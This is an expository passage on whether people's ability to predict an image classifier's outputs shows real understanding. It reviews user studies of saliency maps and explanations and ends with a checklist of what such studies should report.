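A high score on one of these tests does not always mean that the person understands the classifier, though researchers often want to conclude that it does. People can predict well without understanding much. They can also understand something about the classifier without getting any better at predicting its output.

### Predicting without understanding

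Someone who has noticed that storms follow a falling barometer can forecast them fairly well while knowing nothing about air pressure. But if a child pushes the needle down, that person will wrongly expect a storm, because they don't know why a falling barometer normally precedes one.

A participant can predict a classifier's outputs well while being wrong about what it responds to. If nearly all the snowy photographs in a study of the snow-dependent wolf classifier also contain fir trees, a participant who thinks the classifier responds to fir trees will predict most outputs correctly. This participant's accuracy is $1-s$, where $s$ is the share of test photographs on which the snow rule and the fir rule disagree. If the rules disagree on 5 percent of the photographs, the participant will be 95 percent accurate.

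Participants can also predict without a rule by copying the output of the most similar training image. In Im and colleagues' study, about 39 percent of the people who saw explanations only during training mentioned matching images to similar examples, compared with about 6 percent of those who saw explanations throughout. Alqaraawi and colleagues chose examples that were similar to each test photograph, as measured inside the network. Their participants still scored 55 to 61 percent, so matching doesn't guarantee a good score.

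People who see no explanations can match images too, so comparing them with the group that sees explanations removes part of this problem. A researcher could also run a program that copies the classifier's output for the nearest training image and see how well it scores. Matching may still involve some understanding, since a person who has learned which similarities matter to the classifier has learned something about it. But that person may not be able to predict the classifier's output when the researcher covers the snow.

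Simulated users have a similar weakness. According to *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026), language models standing in for participants can bypass the explanations, and their correct predictions are then weak evidence that the explanations were good.

### Understanding without predicting

Conversely, a person may be able to describe a classifier but not predict it. Im and colleagues report something like this from their task with two classifiers. One detected buses and trains, while the other, which they had trained on mislabelled photographs, detected cars, vans and trucks instead. Five of the 12 people with the artificial "oracle" maps mentioned the second classifier's response to cars or other vehicles, compared with one of the six people without maps. Yet the two oracle groups correctly answered 72 and 76 percent of the questions about which classifier to choose, not significantly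 more than the 68 percent for the group without maps.

This is weak evidence that people's descriptions can improve without their predictions improving. Chance could easily produce a difference between five in 12 and one in six (p ≈ 0.6 by Fisher's exact test), and prediction accuracy was also slightly higher with the oracle. The maps may have improved both or neither. In the same study's blurring task, people with maps gave worse descriptions.

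Alqaraawi and colleagues had a larger sample, and their saliency maps changed what people said about the network much more than how well they predicted its output. They suggest this is because someone who knows that ears matter must still do three things that a saliency map for one image doesn't help with: recognise ears at other angles and sizes in a new photograph, judge how far the score would fall without them, and judge whether ears and legs count for more together than separately.

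Participants also overestimated the network's accuracy, predicting that it would be right in 67.3 percent of cases when it was right in 42.9 percent. Someone could know which features the network uses and still predict badly because they underestimate how often it fails. On the other hand, participants who named ears and legs may just have been repeating what the maps highlighted. Naming a feature is weak evidence of understanding unless the researcher can check that the network uses it.

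A low score can also come from difficult test images. If 60 percent of them contain borderline amounts of snow, a participant who knows the snow rule but has to guess on those images will score only about 70 percent.

### Better test items and a more modest claim

Defenders of predictive power can answer the barometer objection by improving the test. More varied photographs make it less likely that one shortcut works on all of them. Better still, the researcher can list the rules participants might adopt, perhaps based on comments from a pilot study, and include photographs for which those rules give different predictions.

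In the snow example, these items would show snow without fir trees or fir trees without snow. Suppose a test of 200 photographs includes ten of them. A participant who knows the snow rule but makes a mistake on one item in ten has a 93 percent chance of getting at least eight of the ten right. Someone who guesses has a 5 percent chance, and someone who follows the fir rule will get nearly all ten wrong. Researchers should report the score on these items separately, because ten wrong answers lower the total score by only five percentage points.

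Questions about changed images serve the same purpose. Covering the snow while leaving the trees visible is like moving the barometer's needle by hand. But a researcher can only tell apart rules that somebody has thought of, and a network trained on 1,000 classes may not follow any rule that fits in a sentence.

Another approach is to remove ways of predicting correctly without understanding. Baer and colleagues used artificial time series so that participants had no prior knowledge or visual intuition to rely on. They assume that anyone who predicts such a classifier better than chance must have understood something of its rule. As an exploratory check, they also asked participants to describe their rules in words. Predicting well and stating the correct rule is stronger evidence of understanding than doing only one of these.

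Baer and colleagues call prediction a "minimal requirement". If explanations can't help people predict a classifier's output in a controlled setting, they are unlikely to improve decisions in practice. This is a reasonable use of the measure if the test was fair and large enough to detect an improvement.

A person who relies on fir trees has high predictive power on the original test but may not understand the classifier. Their score is evidence of understanding, much as an exam result is evidence of what a student knows. The strength of that evidence depends on which other ways of getting the same score the researchers have ruled out.

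### Predicting an AI and deciding with its help

People who can predict a classifier's output may still not make better decisions with it. Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020), in *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI*, argue that people are forced to study the explanations when asked to predict the AI, but can ignore them when making a real decision. They tested this with photographs of food and a simulated AI that judged whether fat made up more than a given percentage of a plate's nutrients. The AI was right on 75 percent of the 24 plates.

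The AI's explanations came in two forms. One showed four plates that the AI supposedly considered similar, and the other listed the main ingredients it had supposedly recognised. Every participant who received explanations saw each form for half of the questions.

In the first experiment, 183 people predicted the AI's decision after seeing the explanations and the true fat content. In the second, 102 other people judged the fat content themselves. Eighteen had no help, 19 saw the AI's recommendation, and 65 saw the recommendation with an explanation.

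| | Similar plates | List of ingredients |
|---|---|---|
| Correct predictions of the AI, all questions | 64% | 64% |
| Correct predictions when the explanation was wrong | 40% | 41% |
| Correct decisions when the AI was right | 78% | 81% |
| Correct decisions when the AI was wrong | 63% | 48% |
| Preferred this form after predicting | 62% | 38% |
| Preferred this form after deciding | 37% | 63% |

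Similar plates and ingredient lists helped people predict the AI equally well, but people making their own decisions were less likely to accept its mistakes when they saw similar plates (p = 0.01). They still preferred the ingredient lists in this decision task. Preferences and trust ratings both reversed between the two experiments. *Evaluating Explainable AI* also found that people's ratings of explanations did not predict how much the explanations helped them answer counterfactual questions.

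The reversal in preferences is clearer than the mismatch in performance, which Buçinca and colleagues call "less pronounced". Over all questions, performance did not differ significantly between the two forms in either experiment. The mismatch appears only on the six of 24 questions where the AI was wrong. But they repeated both experiments with nearly the same setup and got the same main results.

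The prediction task also had weaknesses that the better studies of predictive power avoid. Participants knew the true answer, so anyone who assumed that the AI was always right would have scored 75 percent, well above the actual average of 64 percent. Participants could also see the explanations during the test. Because there was no group without explanations, the experiment can't show whether either explanation improved prediction, only that neither was better than the other.

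People were right 46 percent of the time without the AI and 68 percent with its recommendation alone. Adding an explanation raised this to 74 percent (p = 0.02). But following every recommendation would have given 75 percent, so people with explanations did no better than the AI alone.

In a third study, 11 people made the same decisions while thinking aloud. Eight of them preferred the similar plates, as most people had in the prediction task. Buçinca and colleagues suspect that having to talk made participants pay attention to the explanations. The result fits their account, but the sample was very small. None of the experiments used saliency maps or a real classifier, so they give a reason to test decisions directly but can't be used to estimate how much results from the two tasks usually differ.

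### The classifier's output, the true class and the errors

Chen, Feng and colleagues (2022), in *Machine Explanations and Human Understanding*, make clearer why the two tasks can diverge. They examined 32 papers that measured people's understanding and found that every measure concerned one of three things:

- The task decision boundary divides inputs by their true class, $y(x)$.
- The model decision boundary divides inputs by the classifier's output, $f(x)$.
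- The model error, $z(x)$, is 1 when $f(x) \neq y(x)$ and 0 otherwise.

The classifier that relies on snow shows how different these are:

| Photograph | True class | Classifier's output | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Husky on grass | Husky | Husky | No |
| Husky in snow | Husky | Wolf | Yes |
| Wolf on grass | Wolf | Husky | Yes |
| Wolf in snow | Wolf | Wolf | No |

Someone who knows the snow rule but can't tell a husky from a wolf can fill in the third column perfectly. Their predictive power is 100 percent, but they can't identify any of the classifier's errors. A zoologist who has never seen the classifier can fill in only the second column and can't find the errors either, because that requires knowing both the rule and the animals.

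Predictive power measures knowledge of the model decision boundary, and how much that matters depends on a person's job. Chen, Feng and colleagues suggest that doctors and judges mainly need the true answer. Auditors need to know whether a model's outputs and errors comply with the law, and developers need to find errors so they can change the model. This is a good reply to Buçinca and colleagues on behalf of developers and auditors, who can run a classifier on any image they have but must also anticipate what it will do with images nobody has collected yet. A doctor who sees the output on the screen does not need to predict it.

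#### What people have to bring themselves

Chen, Feng and colleagues also argue that explanations can't help people spot errors unless people contribute their own knowledge. They call this knowledge "intuition", which can be wrong and includes anything relevant to the task, such as knowing where the prostate is when looking for cancer in a scan.

The argument concerns explanations computed from the classifier alone, such as saliency maps. These explanations can help people predict an output they can't see, because the explanation and the output both come from the classifier. This is the paper's first theorem, and it holds even if people know nothing about the subject.

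The second theorem covers people who can see the output. It assumes that the output is the classifier's best guess at the true class. Given the input and the classifier, the explanation adds no information about the true class. So a person with no relevant knowledge can't do better than accept the output, with or without the explanation.

Chen, Feng and colleagues imagine an alien who knows no human language and watches a program sort articles by topic. If the program highlights "basketball" whenever it outputs "sports", the alien can learn to predict the program's output. But it doesn't know what sports are, so it can't tell when the program is wrong. A human reader can, perhaps by judging whether the highlighted feature is relevant at all and whether it supports the program's output.

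Explanations can also teach people something new about the subject. A model that detected fake reviews of Chicago hotels gave weight to the word "Chicago". This looks like a mistake until the reader realises that people who invent a review tend to leave out specific details such as the street or neighbourhood. Working this out teaches the reader about fake reviews as well as about the model.

The theorems describe what is possible for someone who uses information perfectly, not what people typically do. They also allow for modest help. If the alien knew that the program's confidences were reliable, it could tell from a confidence of 0.55 that an error was fairly likely, although accepting the output would still be its best choice.

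An accompanying experiment tested how intuition affects people's agreement with a model. On Prolific, 242 people judged whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year from that person's age and education. They saw a simulated model's prediction and which of the two features it had supposedly relied on. 106 of them saw the features labeled only "A" and "B", which removed most of their intuitions. This group agreed with the model 70.6 percent of the time, versus 54.3 percent for those who saw the real names (p < 0.001).

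The researchers then looked at the 70 people in the second group who thought that education matters more than age and that income rises with both. They agreed with 90.7 percent of predictions when the explanation fitted these beliefs and 83.6 percent when it didn't, although the predictions were the same (p = 0.017). The explanation had some effect, but most people accepted a prediction they already found plausible, whatever reason was given. Chen, Feng and colleagues acknowledge that the experiment doesn't test the theorems directly. It measured whether people agreed with invented predictions, not whether their judgements were correct.

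### Results across 68 studies

Studies use so many different tasks that it is hard to say whether saliency maps help people in general. *How Explainable AI Affects Human Performance* (Müller, 2024) reviewed 68 user studies of how saliency maps affect performance, mostly in image classification. The studies came from 52 publications found in a February 2024 search. The review excluded studies that measured only trust or preference.

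Forty-seven of the studies included a comparison without explanations:

| Effect of saliency maps | Studies | Share of the 47 |
|---|---|---|
| Benefit | 26 | 55.3% |
| No effect | 33 | 70.2% |
| Cost | 14 | 29.8% |

The shares add up to 155 percent because one study can report several outcomes. At least 12 studies must have found both a benefit and no effect, for different conditions or measures. Müller warns against reading much into these figures, because they show only whether an outcome occurred in a study, not how large or consistent it was. A study that found an overall benefit but a harmful effect in one condition counts equally towards both outcomes. The figures therefore don't show that maps help 55 percent of the time. Many "no effect" results may also come from studies too small to detect an effect, and only 52.9 percent of the 68 studies reported any statistical analysis of performance.

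Müller found that results depended more on what a task required of people than on which saliency method they used. The same instruction, to predict the classifier's output, can require quite different reasoning. Colin and colleagues used this instruction in three tasks. Saliency maps helped people detect a bias towards snow and learn how a network separates similar leaves, but didn't help them work out why a network confuses two kinds of fox.

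Across the review, too, saliency maps helped most consistently when people had to find a bias or a bug, which often means noticing that the classifier relies on the wrong part of the image. Maps rarely helped when people had to classify the images themselves, except in comparisons with random guessing. Müller considers maps useful when knowing which parts of the image the classifier relies on is enough to do the task.

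The choice of saliency method mattered less than Müller had expected, and even badly distorted maps often left performance unchanged. More studies found differences between explanation methods (52.9 percent) than found effects of any other factor, but nearly 80 percent of the studies varied the method, while few used more than one task. The influence of the task therefore shows up mainly in comparisons between studies.

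The studies in those comparisons usually differ in their classifiers, images and participants as well as their tasks. Müller also had to infer what each task required from its published description, and acknowledges that this left room for interpretation. The choice of saliency method can also matter a great deal when the task suits saliency maps, as it did when Grad-CAM far outperformed plain gradients on huskies and wolves. That result is consistent with Müller's account, in which the quality of a map should matter only when the task requires the information in it.

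### What a study should report

A predictive-power score is hard to interpret without the following information:

- **Test inputs:** how the researchers chose them, how often the classifier is right on them, and whether they include items on which likely shortcuts fail.
- **Baseline:** the accuracy of people who saw the same examples without explanations, as a percentage and not only as part of a ratio.
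- **Visibility of the explanation:** whether participants could see it during the test or only beforehand, and whether it could reveal the answer.
- **Participants:** how many there were, what they knew about the subject and about machine learning, and how many the researchers excluded from each group.
- **Uncertainty:** a confidence interval for the difference between groups that allows for variation between test items as well as between people.
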